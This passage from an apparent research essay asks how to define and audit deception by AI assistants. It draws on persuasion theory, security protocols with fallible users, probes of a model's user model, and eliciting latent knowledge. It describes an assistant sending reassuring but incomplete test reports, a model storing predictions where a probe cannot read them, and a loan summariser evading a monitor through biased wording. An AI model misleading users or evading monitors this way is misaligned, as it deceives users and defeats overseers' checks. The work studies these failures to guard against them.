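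One of their examples concerns the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative and only 10% of conversations give them anything to gain. Honest people always look others in the eye, whereas manipulative people find it slightly unpleasant and do so only when they have something to gain. Across all conversations, someone who makes eye contact is honest with probability

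0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

In high-stakes conversations, everyone makes eye contact, so it doesn't help a listener tell who is honest, and her credence that the speaker is honest should be 0.5. If she knows only the overall average, her credence will be 0.91. If an auditor tested her belief on a random sample of conversations, it would look accurate, because 91% of the people who made eye contact would be honest. The auditor would find the error only by examining the high-stakes conversations separately.

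A laboratory game gives this theory some support. Each receiver heard from the same sender for twenty periods and learned after each period whether the message was true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. Twenty percent of the senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong. Receivers knew the human senders lied about half the time overall.

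If a receiver assumes that humans lie half the time in every period, four true messages raise her credence that she is facing a truthful machine from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16), or 0.8. She then puts the chance of a lie in the fifth period at 0.1, compared with about 0.35 in the fully rational equilibrium. About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, compared with roughly 14% in the equilibrium. This tactic earned more than the others people used, and most receivers who hadn't yet seen a lie weren't cautious in the fifth period. A model in which three quarters of the players reasoned from averages fitted the main patterns well.

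### Persuading a judge who makes mistakes

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for finding the sender's best strategy also works for many receivers who update incorrectly, as long as their posterior is a systematic distortion of the Bayesian one. Examples include the half-cursed judge and a judge who neglects the base rate, treating guilt and innocence as equally likely before she sees the result.

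The method doesn't cover the trusting judge, because her belief depends on the word the prosecutor uses. She would respond differently to results of "guilty" and "innocent" even if they were equally strong evidence of guilt, whereas a Bayesian would then respond to both the same way.

The table compares the four judges. Every column except the last is based on the original investigation, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The last column gives the most convictions a prosecutor could get by adapting the investigation to the judge.

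| Judge | Credence in guilt after "guilty" | Credence in guilt after "innocent" | Average, all defendants | Average, innocent defendants | Most convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 60 |
| Half-cursed | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 43 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Trusts the report | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 100 |

Both of the half-cursed judge's posteriors are wrong, but they average 0.3, as the Bayesian's do. Checking that beliefs match the true rate on average therefore wouldn't reveal her mistake. Her mistake also makes her harder to exploit, because she convicts only if the Bayesian posterior would be at least 0.7. The prosecutor therefore has to produce a more accurate investigation, which returns "guilty" for only about 13 of the 70 innocent defendants. Her verdicts are then right about 87% of the time,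 compared with 70% for the Bayesian judge.

A prosecutor who designs the investigation for the wrong judge can win no convictions. If the investigation is designed for the Bayesian judge, the half-cursed judge's probability of guilt rises to only 0.4 after a "guilty" result, so the half-cursed judge acquits everyone.

The prosecutor can also fail with a perfectly Bayesian judge if she has another source of information. Suppose an unexpected witness proves that one of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result is guilty. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty and 30 are innocent. If the judge knows that this witness would have appeared only for that one person, her credence in the guilt of each of the others falls to about 0.49, so she acquits them all and convictions drop from 60 to 1.

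Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best*, study senders who worry about this. Such a sender considers only strategies that do as well as possible in the worst case, then picks the one that does best if his own expectations are right. For the prosecutor, this means separating the guilty from the innocent completely. He then gets 30 convictions whatever else the judge learns, whereas any investigation that mixes some innocent people with the guilty could leave him with fewer. His uncertainty about the judge therefore leads him to reveal more. The judge still reasons perfectly, and the sender is uncertain only about what else she learns and how she will act when several responses are reasonable.

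### What the Bayesian model is good for

The Bayesian receiver is still a useful benchmark because it lets an auditor set limits that hold for every sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game than in theirs, where he can commit in advance. If the judge is Bayesian and starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, no prosecutor can get more than 60% of defendants convicted on average, whatever he knows and whether or not he can lie.

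The same reasoning limits how often a sender could make a Bayesian judge at least 95% confident that an innocent person is guilty. Of the defendants she is that confident about, at least 95% must actually be guilty. Only 30 in every 100 defendants are guilty, so this group can include at most about 1.6 of the 70 innocent defendants, or 2.3%. A developer can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the sender's aims or methods, which makes it similar to a cryptographic guarantee.

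The model can also help separate two sources of harm. The Bayesian judge convicts 30 innocent people per 100 defendants because the prosecutor controls what she learns. Teaching her to reason better wouldn't help, but a more informative investigation would. If a prosecutor gets a trusting judge to convict all 70 innocent people, the 40 additional wrongful convictions result from her credulity, and warning her about his methods could prevent them.

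Experiments also support some of the theory's broad predictions. Messages become less informative as the parties' interests diverge. Letting senders commit to a strategy in advance makes their messages more informative when they can lie, and less informative when they can only withhold facts. In the commitment experiments, though, the amount of information people convey differs from what the theory predicts.

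The effect of feedback on silence suggests that people are most likely to resemble Bayesian receivers when they repeatedly find out whether messages were true. A programmer could learn how far to trust her assistant's reports if she often found out whether the modules it had checked worked. But she would need feedback on the cases that matter, since an assistant might be reliable on small jobs and evasive on large ones. She would also have to start learning again if an update changed how it wrote reports. Until she had learned how far to trust them, the 2.3% limit wouldn't apply to her. If a judge trusts every report, for example, a sender can make him certain that all 70 innocent defendants are guilty.

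## How security research models human users

Security researchers also prove theorems about systems that include people, but their models of people differ greatly from the Bayesian receiver. A typical model specifies which information a user holds, such as a password, and what she may do with it, but usually not what she concludes from the messages she reads. The theorems have still exposed serious weaknesses, because an attacker often needs only to get a user to press a button.

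### Ceremonies

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, for example so that a bank can tell which customer is logging in. Designers often analyse only the computers and assume that the customer will check the bank's name before she types her password. *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (Ellison, 2007) proposes analysing the human steps too. A ceremony is a protocol whose participants include people as well as computers, and whose links include screens, conversations and physical objects that carry data. It is secure only if it resists both ordinary attacks and social engineering, which means tricking people. Some protocols that are secure between computers can't meet this standard.

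### Which connections a person needs

In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (2015), Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer asked when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that an attacker controls. The person also has a trusted device, such as a card reader or a printed sheet of codes. In the model, she can send, receive, compare and join messages, pick out parts of them, and make up random values. She has unlimited memory and follows the protocol exactly, but can't encrypt anything without help.

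A user can secretly send the server any message she likes only if she can enter it into the device and the device has a route to the server. That route can pass through the attacker's computer because the device can encrypt the message first.

If the message doesn't have to be secret and the server only has to be sure that it came from the user unaltered, a device with a display can be enough, even if she can't type on it. For example, she types a payment into her computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the payment with a code calculated from the payment and a key that the device shares with the server. She checks the payment and types the code into her computer, which sends the payment and the code to the server. The attacker can't calculate the code for a different payment. He could send the device a different payment to get its code, but she would see the wrong payment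 on the display and refuse to copy the code. The proof therefore relies on her to compare the displayed payment with the one she typed.

### What a fallible user may do

*Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) drops the assumption that people follow the protocol. It defines a human error as any departure from the steps the protocol prescribes, regardless of intent or cause.

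Their infallible user makes no errors. Their untrained user doesn't know the protocol at all. She has a store of labelled items, such as "password", and may send any of them to anyone at any time, so an attacker can learn whatever she knows by asking. Between these extremes are rule-based users, who behave like the untrained user except that they never break certain guidelines. The researchers formalised four guidelines:

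- never send an item with a given label;
- send it only to one named party, over a channel that nobody else can read;
- never accept an item with that label from anyone;
- whenever an item with that label arrives, check that it matches the stored version.

They then used Tamarin, a program that looks for either a proof that a protocol meets a goal in every possible run or an attack that breaks it. One protocol they tested was MP-Auth, which lets a customer log in to her bank from a computer that an attacker controls:

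1. The customer tells the computer which bank she wants, and the computer contacts the bank.
2. The bank sends its name and a fresh random number through the computer to her device.
3. The device displays the bank's name. If it is the right one, she types her user name and password into the device.
4. The device makes up a second random number and encrypts it so that only the bank can read it. It encrypts her user name and password with a key calculated from both random numbers.
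5. The computer passes all this to the bank, which recovers the second number, calculates the same key and checks the password.
6. The bank sends back proof that it has read the second number, and the device displays "success".

Tamarin proved that the login works for the infallible user. It found an attack when the user is untrained. She types her password into the computer, and the attacker then produces every message the bank expects. A single guideline, that she type her password only into the device, is enough to prevent this.

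Payments were harder to protect. After the login, the customer enters a payment on the computer, the bank sends the encrypted details to her device, and she presses OK if they are right. An attacker can substitute his own payment, and an untrained customer will press OK without reading the display. No combination of the four guidelines prevents this while still letting legitimate payments through. Even the guideline about comparing fails, because it applies only to messages she reads, and she can press OK without reading any.

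Basin and colleagues therefore replaced the OK button with a fresh code, displayed beside the payment, that the user has to type in. The user can no longer proceed without looking at the display, and the protocol is now secure for a user who follows the guideline about comparing. An untrained user can still copy the code and ignore the payment next to it.

They compared MP-Auth with five other protocols for logging in with a phone, assuming in each case that the attacker controls the computer. They extended most of the protocols to carry payments. In the table, "any user" means the guarantee holds even for the untrained user, and "no" means it fails even for the infallible one.

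| Protocol | What the customer does | Is the bank sure she took part? | Is the bank sure a payment is hers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronto | Scans a graphic and types the one-time password her device displays | Any user | If she compares |
| Google 2-Step | Types her password and a code from a text message | Any user | If she compares |
| One-time password by text | Types the password from the message | Any user | If she compares |
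| MP-Auth | Types her password into the device | If she types it only there | If she compares (version with a code) |
| Phoolproof | Chooses the bank and enters the payment on her device | No | Any user |
| Sound-Proof | Keeps her device near the computer while both record background noise | No | No |

Modelling human error revealed a difference between Cronto and Phoolproof, which an earlier comparison had given the same security ratings. But "took part" means only that the customer did something after the bank's side of the login began. A customer who reads her code to a fraudster on the phone, thinking he works for the bank, counts as having taken part.

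Phoolproof protects payments whatever the customer does, much as secure encryption withstands every efficient adversary. If the bank accepts a payment, the customer must have entered it on her device, and the device must have signed it. This guarantee is possible because it concerns only her actions, not her beliefs.

### An experiment with bank customers

By 2007, several companies were asking customers to make this kind of comparison. A customer chose an image, and the bank displayed it next to the password box each time she logged in. If the image was missing, she was supposed to withhold her password.

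In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested this on 67 customers of one bank, most of them students. They asked 28 to use their own accounts and 39 to play the role of a doctor with a test account. The tasks were simple, such as checking whether the number of pennies in the account balance was odd or even.

For the last three logins, the researchers made the connection look increasingly unsafe, although it was secure throughout. For the first of these, they removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. For the second, they also replaced the customer's image with a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" image feature. Before the third, they showed a full-page browser warning that recommended closing the site. The table shows how many people entered their passwords anyway. The totals fall because the researchers excluded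 people whose responses they couldn't verify.

| Warning sign | Own account | Playing a role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 |
| Image missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 57 |

People using their own accounts behaved more securely than the role players as a whole (*p* = 0.037). Telling roughly half of the role players that the doctor cared about security made no detectable difference.

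A proof that assumed customers would withhold their passwords when the image was missing would therefore have been correct for 2 of the 25 people using their own accounts. Following the guideline about comparing wouldn't have protected the other 23, because it requires users to check any image they receive, and the page showed none. They needed a guideline against typing the password until the right image had appeared. The attack on MP-Auth's OK button exploits the same gap.

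Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the experiment overestimated how often people ignore such signs in real life. Participants in experiments try to finish their tasks and please the researchers, and these participants had to log in to finish. The risks also increased gradually, which makes people more willing to accept them. Three people had refused to sign the consent form over security concerns, and five others couldn't remember their login details, which Patrick suspected might be an excuse. He suggested asking people to prepare an investment plan instead, so that logging in to the bank would be a minor step in a larger task.

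A colleague of one of the researchers replied in the comments that people who dislike being watched don't necessarily pay more attention to security signs, and that people do forget passwords. The missing eight couldn't have changed the main result, because even if all of them had used their own accounts and withheld their passwords when the image disappeared, 23 of 33 people would still have entered theirs. The pressure to finish the tasks is a more serious problem, and the study can't show how large its effect was. Another commenter pointed out that the images cost so little that they might be worth having even if they stopped only 8% of attacks.

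Patrick also objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether participants thought they were taking a risk. The colleague replied that people's failure to understand the risk was the point of the study. That reply is good enough for predicting how many passwords an attacker could steal, but not for judging deception. One customer might not have noticed that the image was missing, another might have believed the notice about the upgrade, and a third might have trusted the university to protect her account. The notice deceived only the second, but the researchers' software would have recorded the same action for all three.

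One participant explained that he ignored the full-page warning because the correct image appeared after it. He had compared the image correctly, but it was weaker evidence than he thought, because an attacker positioned between a customer and the bank can fetch the image and display it. The companies had encouraged this mistake. Bank of America, for example, told customers that if they recognised the image, they would "know for sure" they were at its real site.

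### Modelling actions and modelling beliefs

A model of actions specifies what a user may do in each situation, and a model of beliefs specifies what she takes to be true. Phishing shows why the difference matters. In Basin and colleagues' model, a user who follows the guideline about passwords sends hers only to the right party, over a channel that nobody else can read. A customer who types her password into a convincing copy of her bank's website has broken this guideline, although she thinks she is following it. The model represents where the password went but not where she thought it was going. (The guideline for MP-Auth is easier to follow, because the right party is a device in her hand.)

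In the version of MP-Auth with a code, the customer checks the display against a payment she has noted on paper. The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes she will not misinterpret her note, and they report that Bernhard Beckert and Gerd Beuster had earlier modelled users who misread the state of an application. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* (Bella and Coles-Kemp, 2012) proposes a broader model that divides a ceremony into layers from the computer network to society and includes the user's beliefs and cultural values, but the paper concentrates on the layer where a person interacts with an interface.

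Recent formal work still concentrates on actions. In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) start from a correct sequence of human steps and use a program to introduce slips. A user might skip a step, add one, replace one message with another of the same type, or do steps out of order. The program also changes the other participants' behaviour to match the slip, and Tamarin then checks for violations of the security goals.

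They applied this to an AI receptionist planned for the headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. A guest scans a booking code, clicks a link sent by email and receives a code that opens the turnstile. If a guest could skip the link and still receive the turnstile code, the ceremony would fail one of its goals, and the designers would have to check whether the real kiosk allowed this. The receptionist uses a language model to talk to guests, but the formal model contains only the codes, the link, and the place and time of the visit, so it can't represent a guest who takes a wrong step because she misunderstood the receptionist.

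Work on electronic voting has a similar gap. *MultiBallot* (2026) presents a system for collecting signatures online in Switzerland. If a voter has successfully verified her signature, the system guarantees that it is on a public board unless an attacker has compromised both the device she signed with and the one she used to check. The guarantee doesn't cover a voter who skips the check or misreads a failed one.

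A voter can also end up with a false belief when the voting system works correctly. Some systems let her challenge the machine to prove that a receipt matches her choice, and then she has to fill in a new ballot. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) argues that the average voter will almost certainly not understand such checks, which might undermine trust in the result. A voter could therefore believe that someone had rigged an election even though every theorem about the voting system held.

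A user can't check a payment against what she intended if she can't tell what the payment data means. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, reports that users often have to approve transactions from data that is technically valid but reveals little about what the transaction will do. Even experienced users rely on a familiar interface, a trusted brand or habit.

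The programmer who reads "All the tests I ran passed" is in a different position, because she understands every word. Researchers could add her to a model like Basin and colleagues', and Tamarin might prove that the assistant sent the sentence and that nobody altered it on the way. She would then "know" the sentence, in the sense that it was in her store of labelled items. To represent her coming to believe that the module works, the researchers would have to add a rule that derives this belief from the sentence. They would include the rule for a trusting reader but not for a wary one. Tamarin could derive the consequences of either choice, but it couldn't determine which one describes the programmer.

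## The AI system's own model of its user

An AI assistant may already contain a rule that predicts what its user will conclude. Chatbots adjust their answers to the person they are talking to, using an internal representation of that person called a user model. A developer could define deception in terms of this model. A system would deceive when it sends a message that its user model predicts will leave the user believing something the system represents as false.

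Suppose the assistant internally gives the module a 0.05 chance of working. The developer's rule forbids any message that the user model predicts will leave the reader with a credence above 0.6 in a claim the assistant puts below 0.1. If the assistant models the programmer as a trusting reader, it predicts that "All the tests I ran passed" will leave her with a credence of 0.95 that the module works, so the rule forbids the sentence. If it models her as a wary reader, it predicts a credence of 0.5, so the rule allows it.

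### The case for the system's own model

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal version of this idea. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.) A software agent, Donald, tries to make another, Ivan, believe something Donald believes is false. Donald starts with a list of Ivan's beliefs. For each possible answer to Ivan's question, the program assumes that Ivan accepts it, derives what he would conclude from it and his other beliefs, and checks whether this is the conclusion Donald wants. It then multiplies Donald's estimate of Ivan's trust by Donald's confidence in the list. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the estimated chance of success is 0.72. A "reckless" Donald, with a threshold of 0.25, goes ahead, while a "cautious" one, with a threshold of 0.75, doesn't.

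The proposal covers much of what definitions of deception mean by intention, because a system that predicts its message will give the reader a false belief, and sends it anyway, hasn't made an innocent mistake. But a system can predict an effect without aiming at it, so the proposal is broader than definitions that also require the system to have the false belief as its goal.

The user model also adapts to the individual. An assistant may have read months of the programmer's messages, so it may have better evidence about how she reads a report than an auditor with a model of a typical programmer. An auditor could also apply the user model to drafts that the assistant never sent, to estimate something no transcript contains, such as what she would have believed if the assistant had listed the failing tests.

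A third advantage is that the standard should become stricter as systems become more capable. A fixed model of readers may miss new ways of misleading them, but a system that predicted its users' beliefs more accurately could be held responsible for more of the false beliefs it left them with.

### How researchers read a user model

Sarkadi and colleagues' program keeps an explicit list of Ivan's beliefs. A language model has no such list, so researchers have to find the information about the user in its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes as it processes text.

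The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user is a child. Researchers set the weights using conversations for which they know the answer, then measure the probe's accuracy on other conversations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the language model might never use it. To test this, researchers shift the activations in the direction that represents a different answer and check whether the model's replies change.

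Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activations. The training data were conversations in which language models played users of each kind. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. To test whether the model's internal representation of the user affected its replies, the researchers asked 30 questions per attribute, set the attribute to opposite values inside the model, and had GPT-4 judge which of the two replies suited which kind of user. The replies matched the setting in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were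 no direct flights.

The dashboard showed 19 people these readings as they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. One man whom the system had classified as a woman kept getting suggestions for dresses, so the incorrect reading still predicted what the chatbot would do.

Viegas (2024), one of the researchers, asked in a talk whether such probes detect attributes of users or only features of their words. A probe classifies someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but it may be responding only to the name of the car.

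More recently, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what a model infers about its user from ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, they used two copies of the same model. One copy read a conversation. The other was given only a multiple-choice question about the user and a 128-number summary of the first copy's activations. They trained the summary so that the second copy's answers would match those the model gives after reading the whole conversation.

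In Llama-3.1-8B, editing this summary changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Editing the full activations by the same amount changed 21%, and random edits changed 13%. The summary edits weren't very selective, since they also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

Holmov and colleagues also found that artificial training data can make probes look better than they are. They scored probes from 0 to 1, weighting each possible value of an attribute equally. Probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations. Chen and colleagues' accuracies of 94% and above may therefore overstate how well their probes would do with real users, as the 78% also suggests.

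One of Holmov and colleagues' attributes is whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it, which is close to the difference between the trusting programmer and the wary one. But in the models' activations, the direction from sceptical to trusting was nearly the same as the direction from adversarial to benign. The average similarity among four such directions was 0.91, where 1 means identical. A probe for trust might therefore mostly detect whether the model represents the programmer as well-meaning, and a well-meaning programmer can still be wary. Also, only about 20% of each user's summary was specific to that user. At least in these small models, the user model seems to adapt to the individual less than the proposal requires.

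### From attributes to beliefs

A person's age or general level of trust can help predict what she will conclude from a report, but the definition needs the prediction itself. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for something closer to such a prediction. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers trained separate probes to predict whether a statement about the pitcher was true and whether Noor believed it.

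They probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Probes could read the true state of the pitcher from many heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Without intervention, Mistral correctly answered 33% of questions about characters' false beliefs. Changing the activations in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised this to 66%, while a random change left it at 33%. The targeted change also lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

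*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar signals in a model that processes video, using characters in a simple grid world. *CoSToM* (2026) instead inserts activations from one copy of a model into a second copy, then asks the second copy what a person in the dialogue believes, wants or intends. But a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant differences in the prompt, while the representations of what is true are fairly stable. An auditor might therefore get two different predictions for the same programmer because someone had reworded the assistant's instructions.

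Noor's belief also follows simply from what she saw, while the programmer's depends on how she interprets a sentence the assistant is about to send. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes testing whether a model represents what comes after its reply by having it write the user's next message. But if the model wrote "great, ship it", the auditor would still have to infer the user's belief from those words, as with the programmer's real replies.

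The auditor also needs to know what the system itself represents as false. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that a probe trained to detect this at the start of a conversation could misread the same model later on, though the paper's experiments cover only a few conversations.

### When the system being checked supplies the standard

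Even if better probes solved these problems and the auditor could read the assistant's user model perfectly, the reading would show only what the assistant predicts the programmer will believe, and that prediction may be wrong. If the assistant treats every programmer as wary, the rule will allow "All the tests I ran passed" even for a trusting reader. Holmov and colleagues note that a model's belief about its user "has no external ground truth". That is reasonable when the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, but it is a serious drawback when the aim is to protect the user, because the auditor then has to trust part of the system being audited.

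Some users would also get less protection than others. Averaged over all turns, Chen and colleagues' readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study had only 11 women and 8 men, too few to establish how large the gap is in general. But if the assistant predicted women's beliefs less accurately, it could mislead them more often while following the rule equally well for everyone.

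As with Thormann's definition, a system with a very crude user model could mislead people without deceiving them. Sarkadi and colleagues accept this consequence. If Donald has no model of Ivan's mind and Ivan comes to believe something false, they say the result "cannot be called deception", because Donald couldn't have planned it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "deception", but it would let a developer meet the standard by making the assistant worse at predicting its users.

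Experiments suggest that an AI system doesn't need a good model of its user to influence them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a game about choosing between three policies. Nine facts describe the policies' effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. If the persuader reveals two particular facts, the target should switch to the policy the persuader wants, but revealing everything leads the target to a different policy. So the persuader has to work out what the target knows and values, then disclose selectively.

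The first target was a program that always chose the best policy given its fixed values and the facts it had. When o3 could see the program's information and values, it succeeded in 65% of games. When it had to find these out by asking, it succeeded in 6%, while human persuaders succeeded in 29%. But when the targets were people and this information was still hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of those playing the role with assigned values and 43% of those using their own. Human persuaders persuaded 34% and 37%, respectively. In the role-playing games, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values an average of only 0.4 times per game, and it disclosed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did.

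The differences between o3 and the human persuaders in these last two comparisons weren't statistically significant, and the results for o3 come from only 43 and 23 games. The program also revealed information about itself only when asked, whereas people may have told o3 what it needed to know without being asked. Moore and colleagues add that o3's failure against the program could reflect poor planning or memory rather than a poor model of other minds. The game also didn't show that o3 had misled anyone, since the people playing a role never chose a worse policy than the program would have chosen from the same disclosures. The experiments do show that a system can change many people's choices without first learning much about them. If an assistant did this with reassuring but incomplete reports, the auditor might find no prediction of a false belief in the assistant.

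### Training against a probe

A developer might use the probe in training, penalising the assistant whenever the probe detects a prediction that the user will hold a false belief. The assistant could then learn to write clearer reports, or it could learn to store the prediction where the probe doesn't detect it.

For example, suppose two activations contain the assistant's prediction that the programmer will end up at 0.95. The probe reads the first, and the part of the network that determines the wording uses the second. Training could lower the prediction in the first to 0.5 without changing the second. The probe would then detect no deception, but the assistant would write the same sentence as before. Information about users does seem to be spread out in this way. In Chen and colleagues' study, the probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the ones that changed the chatbot's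 replies most reliably.

Smith and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a monitor read a model's output rather than its activations. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, but the monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, so the discrimination continued after the mentions had stopped. A probe might be harder to evade than this monitor, but training would put the same kind of pressure on the model to evade it. A developer could reduce that pressure by using the probe only for audits.

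### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a further problem with reading what a system represents as true. The researchers imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and fool the camera so that the footage looks normal. The predictor may represent the theft, because it has to model events in the vault to forecast the footage. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

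The obvious method is to train the reporter to match people's answers to such questions in many cases. At least two kinds of reporter could result from this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person looking at the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief has fooled the camera, however, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there.

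Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. If people answer 1,000 questions and the footage misleads them on 20, a perfect translator matches 980 of their answers and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Giving people more cameras and more time would reduce their mistakes, but the reporter could then learn to simulate the better-informed people. The developer could also favour simpler reporters in training, hoping that translation is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues reply that translation might not be simpler if the predictor represents the vault very differently from how people do.

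The stories about Noor contain a small version of the problem. When she sees the swap, her belief matches the truth, so a probe trained only on such stories could learn to report either her belief or the truth. Zhu and colleagues could separate the two because they knew what was in the pitcher and also had stories in which Noor was wrong. Christiano and colleagues worry about cases in which no person knows the truth.

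A human simulator is possible only if the system contains a model of humans. To match people's answers better than the translator does, the simulator has to predict both their mistakes and their correct judgements. The predictor might already contain this model, or the reporter might develop it in training. The model would represent the people who supplied the training answers, so it might predict the programmer's beliefs badly.

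An auditor applying the self-referential definition would want both kinds of reporter, one that translates what the assistant represents about the module and one that simulates the programmer. The auditor would judge a report deceptive if the translator's answer was "broken" and the simulator's was "works". But if the supposed translator were another human simulator, both would output "works" after a reassuring report, and the auditor would pass the report.

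The same problem can arise when the developer tries to read the user model. Suppose the developer uses answers from hired labellers to train a reporter to state what the programmer will believe. If the labellers assume that programmers read carefully, the reporter may learn to give answers based on that assumption, even if the assistant predicts that the programmer will skim.

A different training method could avoid relying on such answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a decoder to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, so the correct answer is what the model does rather than what a person thinks it represents. This removes the reward for imitating people's mistakes. But if an assistant would write "All the tests I ran passed" whether or not it represented the module as broken, a decoder could predict the sentence perfectly without detecting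 how the assistant represented the module.

### Checking the user model against real users

Researchers can check the programmer's beliefs more easily than the assistant's representation of the module, because they can ask her. They could read the credences that the assistant predicts users will have in many reports, show users those reports, and compare the predictions with their answers. If the assistant predicted an average of 0.5 and users reported an average of 0.8, its user model would overestimate their wariness. This check wouldn't require trusting the assistant's own standard, although people's stated credences are imperfect evidence of their beliefs.

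The researchers would have to make sure that the assistant treats test users as it treats others. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher or works at certain AI organisations. For example, they can report less confidence about their own behaviour. An assistant could likewise model the auditor accurately and the programmer poorly.

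Another system's user model could provide a simpler check. Holmov and colleagues transferred summaries of users between three models when the models disagreed about the user. The receiving model's conclusion changed to match the other's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random transfer. The models' representations of users are therefore partly compatible, which would make them easier to compare. But systems trained on similar data may make similar mistakes about people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test with users.

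To guard against crude user models, the developer could hold the assistant to the stricter of two predictions, its own and one from a separate model tested on real readers. If the assistant predicts 0.5 after "All the tests I ran passed" and the separate model predicts 0.95, the rule would forbid the sentence. The assistant could then no longer pass by having a crude model of its users, but the developer would again have to supply a model of humans from outside the assistant.

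## Language models that stand in for people

A developer who needs a model of readers that doesn't come from the assistant itself could ask another language model to play the reader. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a given person or group would. An auditor could show "All the tests I ran passed" to a thousand simulated programmers and ask each one how likely it is that the module works. This would take far less human time than the thousands of hours that Tarsney estimated for evaluating one model. But the answers are useful only if real programmers would give similar ones.

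### Building and scoring a simulated respondent

The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt. For the programmer, the prompt might give her age, job and years of experience. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real respondents to American surveys, and compared its answers with the respondents' own. GPT-3 reproduced many of the differences between groups.

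A richer prompt includes things the person has said. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered questions as each person. Researchers call such simulations digital twins. Anyone can build twins of about 2,000 Americans with the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains their answers to over 500 questions.

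Developers can also train a model on human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments.

Researchers score a simulated respondent, or "twin", by comparing its answers with the real person's. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a person repeats 80% of her answers when asked again and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin's relative accuracy is 85%. Park's team reported that same figure for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The Twin-2K-500 twins scored 88%, because they matched 72% of people's answers and people repeated about 82% of their own.

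### Averages, individuals and variety

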